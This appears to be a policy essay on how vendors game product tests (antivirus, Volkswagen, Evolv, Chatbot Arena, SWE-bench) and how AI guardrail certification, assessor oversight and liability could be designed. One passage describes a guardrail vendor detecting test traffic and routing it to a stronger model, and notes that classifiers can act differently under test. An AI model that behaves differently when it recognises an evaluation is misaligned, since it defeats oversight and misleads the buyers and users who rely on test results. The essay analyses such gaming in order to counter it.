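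The shortcut was a security risk, because a virus with one of those names could also escape the scan. Unlike Qihoo's configuration, the shortcut was in all recent public versions. Tencent manager Wu Bo argued that the company had submitted exactly what its users had, and that a minimal loss of security was worth a remarkable gain in speed (He Yini, *Tencent to sue testing lab over cheating claims*, 2015). But the testers found little benefit for ordinary users, who don't run only the programs in AV-TEST's benchmark.

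Tencent threatened to sue AV-TEST. The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015) reports that all three testers withdrew Tencent's awards for that year. Wu, however, said AV-Comparatives had let the awards stand because the shortcut did not affect its tests.

Tencent probably learned which programs were in the test from its own software. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin told The Register that each copy sent data back to the company, which made it "very difficult to keep anything secret".

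In a comment on Cluley's *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests* (2015), a reader who had worked on antivirus software 25 years earlier fairly blamed the testers for not renaming the files before each test, which would have taken seconds.

### AMTSO's standard and the NSS Labs dispute

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members are mostly vendors, later adopted rules that address both tricks. Under AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), a vendor that signs up as a "participant" in a test must disclose any unusual difference between the tested product and the one customers get, and any feature that treats files differently because of names that testers are known to use. In return, it can check how the tester configured its product and publish comments on the result. No vendor, whether a participant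 or not, may change its product during a test to affect the outcome.

Signing up is optional, and only two of the eight vendors in a test published in August 2026 were participants, according to AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026), so the standard did not require these disclosures from the other six. AMTSO checks the tester's procedure but does not vouch for the results. The 2019 rules also let a tester offer its dispute process only to vendors that buy consulting from it, as long as it discloses this. A paying vendor could then get mistakes in its own score corrected while mistakes in its rivals' scores remained.

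Testers must announce their plans at least five business days in advance. NSS Labs, a testing company in Texas, compared this to giving vendors the answers before the exam. The plan describes the kinds of threat and where the samples come from, and doesn't have to include the samples. But the standard only calls it unfair to show samples early to some vendors and not others, so it may allow testers to show them early to all vendors.

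In 2018 NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, alleging that they had conspired to keep it from testing their products. AMTSO claimed protection under a law that shields standards bodies from some antitrust claims if they balance the interests of their members. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) urged the court not to assume that AMTSO met this condition, since AMTSO conceded that vendors outnumbered testers. Even a rule requiring 70% of votes is little evidence of balance if one group holds that share. Schwabe, Williamson & Wyatt's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO* (2019) notes that vendors outnumber testers in the market too, so any body open to the whole industry would have this problem unless it gave testers extra votes.

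The judge dismissed the claims in August 2019, partly because NSS Labs had not shown harm to the market. NSS Labs could have amended its complaint but dropped the case that December, according to SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*.

An earlier dispute shows why vendors want to check a test. In 2017 CrowdStrike asked a court to stop NSS Labs from publishing a poor rating of its Falcon product, but the judge refused and NSS Labs published it. SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing* reports that NSS Labs apologised two years later as part of a settlement. NSS Labs admitted that its testing was incomplete and that it had not properly configured Falcon to block attacks. The terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far the cost of the lawsuit influenced the apology.

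### Volkswagen's two engine settings

Volkswagen could design its diesel cars to detect emissions tests without knowing a tester's plans, because American regulators ran the tests in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published pattern of speeds. Software in the cars monitored the steering wheel, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When the readings matched a test, the car used its full pollution controls. Otherwise it reduced them, and on the road it could emit up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

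The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars in ordinary driving, using portable equipment carried in the cars. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the emissions limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens passed in the laboratory. The BMW's result made it unlikely that the equipment or the roads had caused the Volkswagens' high readings.

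The researchers published their findings in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars that December, but California's regulator tested repaired cars and found their emissions still too high. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

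A guardrail vendor could also recognise a test, because a new account that sends thousands of unrelated messages in an hour, many copied from published collections, doesn't look like a chatbot serving customers. The vendor could then send that traffic to a larger, more accurate model than its customers get. A classifier can behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, since Fomin's experiments showed that classifiers learn to recognise which collection a message comes from.

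### Evolv's missing knives

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners to schools and stadiums and advertised them as using AI to tell weapons from harmless objects. In 2021 a sports security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi tested the scanner and published a favourable report. A fuller version, which the trade publication IPVM obtained through a public records request, showed that the scanner had missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. With so few walk-throughs, the true miss rate could plausibly have been from 22% to 63%, but even the lowest rate in that range would matter to a school.

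IPVM also obtained emails and reported that Evolv had helped edit the public version. The testers had recorded the misses, so they may have measured honestly, but they let the company they were testing influence what buyers could read. Evolv argued that publishing such details would help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold instructions for getting a particular knife past the scanner, but not the miss rate, which a school needs to decide whether to have guards search bags as well.

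The company had also claimed that the UK government had tested and approved its technology, but the BBC found this to be untrue, according to Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims*.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Evolv in November 2024 over its AI-powered security scanners. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* reports the agency's allegation that the scanners missed a seven-inch knife later used in a school stabbing, while flagging harmless items. According to the complaint, the school raised the scanner's sensitivity after the stabbing, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. The digital rights group EFF highlighted the FTC's allegation that the product was fundamentally no different from a metal detector.

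The settlement let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It also bars Evolv from misrepresenting its products' performance, including "testing, or the results of any testing", according to the FTC. Evolv did not have to pay a fine. In a statement quoted by Government Technology, its interim chief executive praised customers' "diligence in researching, testing and ultimately deploying" the product, but the public report available to schools did not include the figure for knives.

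### Choosing the best of many AI models

Developers of AI models also compete for published scores. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. A developer could publish its best score and withhold the others.

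Choosing the highest-scoring of several variants inflates the score even if every variant is equally good. Suppose that luck shifts a model's score with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 equally good models would then score about 20 points too high on average. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, the copies' scores differed by 17 points. Votes cast after a launch should gradually remove the part of the score due to luck, but the developer will already have received publicity for the inflated score.

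Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competing developer. The website's operators disputed some of the findings and said that any developer could test models before release. In April 2025 Meta had also advertised a second-place score from an "experimental" chat version of a Llama 4 model. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. This resembles what Qihoo did, except that Meta labelled the higher-scoring version as experimental.

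AI models can also become too familiar with a public test without any private trials. SWE-bench asks models to fix real faults in well-known software projects. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) reports that models could name the file that needed fixing up to 76% of the time from a description of the fault alone. For projects outside the benchmark, the best figure was 53%. The models may have memorised the answers or may know popular projects well, but either way their scores are a poor guide to how they would do on a company's private code.

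### Countermeasures and their costs

No single measure would have exposed all of these vendors:

| Measure | What it could have exposed | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the product anonymously | Qihoo's test version | Volkswagen's software, which customers' cars also had |
| Hold back the test cases | Tencent's list of file names | Evolv's edits, made after the test |
| Test in live use | Volkswagen's emissions on the road | Private trials that a developer doesn't mention |
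| Register trials in advance | Meta's 27 variants | Qihoo's test version |
| Publish every result | Evolv's misses | Tencent's shortcut, until someone renamed the files |

An anonymous buyer has to get the product the way customers do, in the vendor's main market. NSS Labs accused many vendors, including CrowdStrike, of using licences that forbid testing without their consent, according to SearchSecurity. Vendors of business software also tend to ask who is buying. A regulator could make vendors waive testing bans as a condition of approval, and the laboratory could use the account of a willing chatbot operator. The laboratory might still set the product up badly, as NSS Labs did. It could show the vendor the configuration after the test but before publication, and repeat the test if the vendor found a real mistake. That would add weeks and the price of a second test.

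Held-back test cases are expensive because an online vendor can keep every message it receives, so the laboratory can't safely reuse them. Suppose finding and labelling a harmful message costs $10 and a test needs 2,000 of them. A fresh set for each of 40 vendors would cost $800,000. If the laboratory tested all 40 products on the same day, it would need only one set, costing $20,000. But a vendor that released a new version a month later would have to wait for the next round or pay for its own set. Vendors also can't challenge wrong labels on messages they haven't seen. The laboratory could publish the messages after the test and never use them again.

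Testing in live use takes more staff time and gives less precise results. When the EU introduced road tests for new car models in 2017, it initially let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, partly because portable equipment is less accurate. For the chatbot, testers could hold invented conversations through ordinary accounts. If the classifier flagged 500 of them and staff spent 15 minutes on each, the test would take up 125 hours of staff time that people in real distress might need. To spare the staff, a supervisor who knew about the test could take over each invented conversation once the classifier had flagged it. Reading real conversations instead would avoid diverting staff from people in distress, but it would intrude on users' privacy and find very few conversations that the classifier had missed.

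Registration matters because a vendor can keep buying tests until it passes one. Suppose a classifier actually misses 6% of harmful messages, and a test uses 500 such messages and allows a miss rate of up to 5%. The classifier has about a 20% chance of passing by luck. With five separate tests, its chance of passing at least one rises to 67%. A public register would show buyers the failed tests as well as any passes, though it would not change those odds. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials in advance.

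AMTSO posts test plans on its website, but under the 2019 rules it removes the details if the tester withdraws the test and never publishes it. A useful register would keep records of abandoned tests. Registering a test takes little work, but an entry might reveal an unreleased product to competitors, so the regulator might have to seal some entries until launch. It would also have to exempt ordinary testing during development, so a vendor could still practice for the test in private.

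A tester that publishes every result can lose money and access. CrowdStrike went to court over a bad rating, and by 2019 NSS Labs was hiding the names of vendors with low scores. In 2025 Trend Micro objected to a test by MRG Effitas, partly over which product the laboratory had tested. The laboratory dropped Trend Micro from the report under its opt-out policy, and AMTSO (2025) still confirmed that the test met its standard. Trend Micro may have been right about the product, but readers of the revised report can't judge that. A regulator could instead require the laboratory to publish a disputed result with the vendor's objection beside it.

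Laboratories would also need some legal protection, since a small one might withdraw an accurate report rather than pay to defend it in court. A law could protect results that a laboratory published in good faith while still letting vendors claim compensation for careless mistakes. Without that right, a small vendor could lose its customers because a laboratory had left its product's main protection switched off, and have no way to recover its losses.

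## Keeping, withdrawing and relying on a certificate

A certificate describes a product as it was when it was tested. A month later, the vendor may retrain the self-harm classifier, and the operator may open the chatbot to younger users. Testing after every change would be slow and expensive, but waiting until the certificate expires could leave a broken classifier in use for a year or more. A regulator therefore has to decide in advance which changes require a new test.

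The first version of California's SB 813 would have required each certifier to set "technical thresholds for updates requiring renewed certification", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Under a later version, an applicant's ability to judge when a system needed reassessment would have been considered, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The final law contains neither rule, though the state agency could still add one to its criteria.

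### Approving changes in advance

The FDA lets manufacturers of medical devices that use machine learning submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their application. The agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but it must follow the plan exactly. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, warn that a manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device.

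In the FDA's examples, a plan can cover changes that help a device do the same job better, but not changes that give it a new job or new users. A maker could plan to retrain a patient monitor so that it raises fewer false alarms, but adding a new kind of prediction would need a new application. A maker could also plan to extend a tool that examines skin lesions to other smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard, but could not use the plan to turn it from a tool for doctors into one for patients.

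*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update made under such a plan. The device, Fibresolve, helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

A guardrail would need both a fixed limit on its miss rate and a comparison with its previous version. Suppose the vendor's classifier misses 5% of harmful messages, and a rule allows each update to be up to half a percentage point worse than the last because small differences are hard to measure. After ten updates, the classifier could miss 10% without breaking the rule. A fixed limit prevents this drift. The comparison with the previous version catches a sudden drop in performance for one language or age group that the overall figure hides.

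A plan for the classifier might look like this:

| Change | What has to happen before launch |
|---|---|
| The vendor retrains the same model on newer English messages | The laboratory runs a short test with new messages |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model | The laboratory repeats the full test |
| The vendor adds Portuguese | The laboratory runs a full test in Portuguese and a short one in English |
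| The operator changes the threshold | The laboratory recalculates the error rates from the scores it has on file |
| The operator admits younger teenagers | The laboratory tests messages typical of that age group |

The main difference from the FDA's system is who does the testing. Under an authorised plan, the device maker tests its own update and keeps the records, which the FDA might not see unless it inspects the company. A guardrail vendor that tested its own updates could likewise choose messages that flatter its product, so a laboratory should hold the test set. Experience with these plans is also limited. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that only a minority of the devices the agency authorised in 2024 had a documented plan.

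### Quarterly tests under AIUC-1

AIUC, a start-up that insures AI agents, runs a certification scheme called AIUC-1. Outside auditors accredited by AIUC examine an agent's safeguards, and AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, according to the *Response to Consultation* it sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026. The certificate lasts 12 months but stays valid only if the agent undergoes technical testing at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, a certified vendor. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists what the quarterly tests look for, including high-risk advice, deception and answers outside the agent's intended role.

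In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) joined AIUC in offering a certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The two organisations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The AICPA has long experience of setting rules for auditors, but its members could also gain work from the scheme.

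In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask the vendor for the latest quarterly results. AIUC-1 also doesn't define "AI agent", which leaves the vendor to decide what to submit. A buyer should therefore check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered.

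Zeltser is more concerned that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents failed. That gives AIUC a reason to test carefully for the failures it insures against, but no outside body checks whether it does. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence".

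Even with quarterly tests, a fault can go undetected for three months. The chatbot in the running example receives 1,000 messages a day that show a real risk of self-harm. If an update made the day after a test raised the miss rate from 5% to 15%, the classifier would miss about 9,000 more of these messages before the next test. Requiring a test before each significant update would prevent this, but only for changes that somebody noticed and declared. Scheduled tests can also catch gradual changes, such as new slang among users.

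AIUC recommends that banks combine the two. Its response lists changes that should prompt a reassessment, including a new model version, altered instructions, new tools or permissions, a different group of customers and a serious incident. It defines a material change as one "reasonably capable of altering" the risk or an earlier conclusion about it. The bank would retest only the affected parts if it could show that the rest had not changed. This saves money, but the extent of a change is open to dispute, and a vendor in a hurry will tend to understate it.

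The operator can detect some undeclared changes with little effort by sending the classifier the same 200 messages each night and comparing the scores with the previous night's. An unchanged classifier should give almost identical scores, so a sudden shift would suggest that the vendor had updated it, and the operator could then ask for a new test. The operator couldn't use these messages to measure accuracy, because the vendor could learn to recognise them.

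### Checking the assessors

Assessors can also get worse after approval. An inspector who visits a laboratory unannounced can ask for the raw scores behind last week's report before anyone has time to fabricate them. The visit is inexpensive if the inspector examines two or three reports closely. The regulator could instead require a laboratory abroad to send the files within a few hours.

California's register of AI auditors depends on complaints, but complaints rarely reveal that a laboratory passed a vendor it should have failed. Most come from vendors that failed, so a regulator that judged laboratories by the number of complaints would reward lenient laboratories.

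Incident reports can help reveal those passes. Suppose 500 chatbots use the same classifier, and each operator learns of one serious missed message every five years. Each operator could reasonably attribute its case to bad luck, but a regulator that collected the reports would see about 100 a year. The regulator would need to know the product, version, threshold and testing laboratory. AIUC suggests that banks also record near misses, in which somebody noticed a failure in time. With a chatbot, a near miss might be a conversation that the classifier passed but an employee happened to read.

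A high number of incidents doesn't prove that a laboratory was careless, because its clients may have more users. The regulator would have to compare the number of incidents with the number of messages each product handled, and then repeat the original test.

### Public inspection of audit firms

The most developed public system for checking private assessors covers the accountants who audit companies listed on American stock markets. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year, reviews parts of selected audits and publishes a report on each firm.

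The figure that attracts most attention is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. For the four largest firms together, known as the Big Four, the rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, gives the 2025 rates for each firm:

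| Firm | Deficiency rate, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Deloitte | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 5% |
| PwC | 9% |
| KPMG | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 33% |
| BDO | 34% |

Rates elsewhere are higher. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB put the rate at 39% in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. It found faults in 66% of the brokerage-firm audits it examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

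An audit can be deficient even when the client's accounts are correct, so these figures don't show how often accounts were wrong. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) lists three deficient audits out of 64, and the inspectors did not find that Deloitte had given an incorrect opinion in any of them. In one, Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that a client used to record some of its revenue. The prices may have been correct, but Deloitte lacked the evidence to be sure. The inspectors usually can't tell whether the accounts were correct either, because they see the auditor's files and not the client's books.

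The rate also doesn't apply to all of a firm's audits. Of the 64 Deloitte audits it inspected, the PCAOB chose 48 because they looked risky, four for a special review of current topics and 12 at random. All the deficient audits in 2024 and 2025 were among those chosen for risk, so the 24 chosen at random across the two years had no deficiencies. With 95% confidence, that supports a true rate below about 12% in the parts of audits that inspectors examined. The PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable between years or firms because it inspects a different mix each time.

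In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, asks whether the Big Four really improved so much in a single year. The earlier trend pointed to a rate of about 14% to 17% for 2025, but the actual rate fell to 8%. Kramer puts the odds that chance alone explains the fall at 1 in 14,000. His calculation doesn't show whether the cause was better audits, gentler inspectors or an easier selection of audits to inspect.

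Kramer suspects that oversight had become gentler. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. The four reports' dates were also spread over nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. This could mean that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings. Kramer acknowledges that this is speculation, since the law keeps the process secret. The Big Four had also already been improving for two years.

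An AI regulator could avoid some of this doubt by publishing the results of random back-checks separately from those of inspections targeted at risky work. It could also publish any findings it dropped after a laboratory objected, and explain why it dropped them.

The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm fails to address them. It published such criticisms of two firms in one batch of reports (PCAOB, 2026). The threat of publication gives firms a reason to fix the problems, and publication is a penalty the board can use without putting a firm out of business. But clients can spend a year relying on a firm without knowing about the weaknesses the board has found, unless the firm chooses to tell them.

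### Suspending and withdrawing approval

The Big Four audit about 80% of the American stock market by value, which makes it very hard to close one. In 2002 a jury convicted the accountancy firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in the Enron case, and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save it. That year KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters, but prosecutors agreed not to pursue a criminal conviction if it paid $456 million and reformed. Many commentators thought the prosecutors were influenced by the fear of leaving only three large audit firms.

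Markets for AI assessors could be just as small. If four laboratories of equal size tested all guardrails and the regulator removed one, each of the others would have to do a third more work. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025 that probably only a handful of organisations, including Fathom, had the expertise to certify AI.

A laboratory has less to fear from being caught giving a false pass if it knows the regulator can't do without it. Smaller penalties are more believable than a threat to withdraw approval completely. The regulator could suspend a laboratory's approval for agent monitors while letting it continue to test text classifiers. It could also bar the laboratory from taking new clients, or repeat half of the laboratory's tests and charge it for them. If the regulator found invented data, it would still have to withdraw approval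 completely, even if it needed the laboratory.

An accreditation scheme would need a plan for the certificates already issued by a laboratory that loses its accreditation. The EU's medical device regulation lets certificates remain valid for nine months after a notified body loses its designation, if a national authority confirms that the device raises no safety concern and another notified body agrees in writing to take over. Without such a rule, a regulator might tolerate a bad laboratory to avoid disrupting its clients.

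Suspending a product's certificate can itself be dangerous. If the chatbot operator had to switch off its classifier on the day of the suspension, it would miss every harmful message rather than 15%. The regulator could instead order a temporary measure, such as a lower threshold or a return to the previous version. Under the FDA's plans, makers state in advance when they will return to an earlier version.

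### What a certificate means in court

Suppose the classifier misses a user's messages, the user is seriously hurt, and the family sues the chatbot's developer. The developer produces a certificate. Between 2025 and 2026, SB 813 gave three different answers about what that would mean:

| Version | Effect of the certificate or audit |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
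| May 2025 | A presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which the family could rebut |
| Law of September 2026 | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that immunity removes a reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. It also criticised how the state would choose and check certifiers, because an applicant would assess its own independence and the Attorney General could not modify its plan. Fathom hoped to become a certifier, so it stood to gain from a law that made certificates valuable. The opponents included both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people.

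The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the second version, which would have changed less for the developer than it may seem. A family suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption would probably have mattered most in persuading juries and ending weak cases early. But it would have made it harder for a family with little evidence to win, and developers usually hold most of the evidence about how a system works.

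Supporters of legal protection reasonably argue that companies need some reward for volunteering. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom was promoting similar laws in other states. However, legal protection also makes a false pass more valuable. A developer that expected to save $5 million in damages could afford to pay much more for a certificate, and would have a stronger reason to leave an assessor that refused one. Legal protection is therefore easier to justify when someone other than the developer chooses the assessor and repeats a sample of its work.

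The final text, reproduced by CalMatters, applies to an audit that follows a standard identified under the law. A court may consider the audit alongside other facts, such as whether the developer ignored complaints. The audit could also help the family, because the report would be damaging evidence if the auditor warned that the classifier missed indirect hints and the developer did nothing. The law also prevents a court from finding a developer liable solely because it failed to meet one of these standards.

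#### Patients against TÜV Rheinland

The family might also sue the assessor. After the French implant maker PIP collapsed, patients sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had approved PIP's quality system. The patients had no contract with TÜV Rheinland, and courts disagreed about whether it owed them anything.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000 from the notified body TÜV Rheinland. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies' work is meant to protect patients. They did not have to carry out routine surprise visits or product tests, but they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. The court left compensation to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim that June because nothing showed that TÜV Rheinland had received such evidence.

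In 2020 the German court nevertheless confirmed that a notified body can be liable to patients if it neglects its duties, and sent a health insurer's case back to the lower court that had ruled out such claims. In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and the country's highest civil court revived the claims in 2018. In 2021 the Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

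Under reasoning like the Court of Justice's, an AI laboratory's liability would depend partly on what it knew. Once an operator reported that a certified classifier was missing obvious messages, the laboratory could no longer argue that routine checks were not required. Liability to users would also increase the cost of a false pass, which should discourage leniency. But a small laboratory may not be able to pay large claims or buy insurance against them, so a legislature might require insurance and cap damages for honest mistakes.

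### The TRUSTe seal

Most people who rely on a certificate see only a logo, and never read the report behind it or go to court. From the late 1990s, websites paid TRUSTe for a seal to show that they followed its privacy rules. In *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared these sites with others, using safety ratings from a company that tested websites for spam and unwanted software. He found that sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

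Adverse selection can produce this result even if the seal makes no site worse. Suppose 900 of 1,000 websites are honest and 100 are not. Dishonest sites gain more from looking trustworthy, so 30% of them buy the seal, compared with 10% of honest sites. If the certifier accepts everyone, 25% of the sites with the seal are dishonest (30 of 120), while 8% of the sites without it are (70 of 880).

TRUSTe's seal covered privacy policies, while Edelman's ratings covered other kinds of bad conduct. A site could keep its privacy promises and still send too much email, but visitors were unlikely to make that distinction. Edelman did not find the same problem with a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, which had stricter entry checks, so seals need not attract the worst companies. Under California's voluntary system, strict assessments would attract developers confident of passing, while lax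 ones would appeal most to developers with something to hide.

TRUSTe told the public that it reviewed every certified site each year, but the FTC alleged in 2014 that it had skipped the annual review in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its certification process. Visitors could not tell when a seal was out of date, because sites displayed the same logo whether or not they had been reviewed. A guardrail certificate could avoid this problem if its logo linked to a regulator-run page showing the tested version, the date and any suspension.

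### When no one has accredited the tool

American law forbids deceptive claims even by vendors that have never sought a certificate, and the FTC expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before advertising it. In April 2025 the agency announced a case against Workado, an Arizona company that had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the tool to be only 53% accurate on general text, little better than tossing a coin.

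The FTC said the developers had trained the tool mainly to judge academic writing, while Workado sold it for blogs and other general material. A buyer could not have learned this from the 98% figure alone. The final order, issued in August 2025, imposes no fine but requires Workado to have reliable evidence for future accuracy claims, keep that evidence and notify customers of the settlement.

Unlike accreditation, deception law covers every vendor immediately, needs no agreed test method and costs honest companies very little. But it usually takes effect only after customers have bought the product. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind, as in its case against the scanner company Evolv, though it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order. The agency also has to find the false claim and pay for the investigation, so most small vendors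 will never be investigated.

The law works best against precise claims. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patients' records and had advertised fewer than one severe error per 100,000 summaries. The attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate, which the company denied. By the rule of three, supporting such a claim would take about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe errors, and a regulator can ask to see those summaries.

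By contrast, a court might dismiss a phrase like "industry-leading accuracy" as ordinary sales talk. Vendors that follow these cases may decide it is safest to publish no figures, which would leave buyers knowing even less. A legislature could prevent this by requiring anyone who sells a guardrail for a high-risk use to state its miss rate and false alarm rate, along with the threshold and messages used to measure them. Deception law would then apply to a vendor that stated them falsely, even if no accredited laboratory had tested its product.
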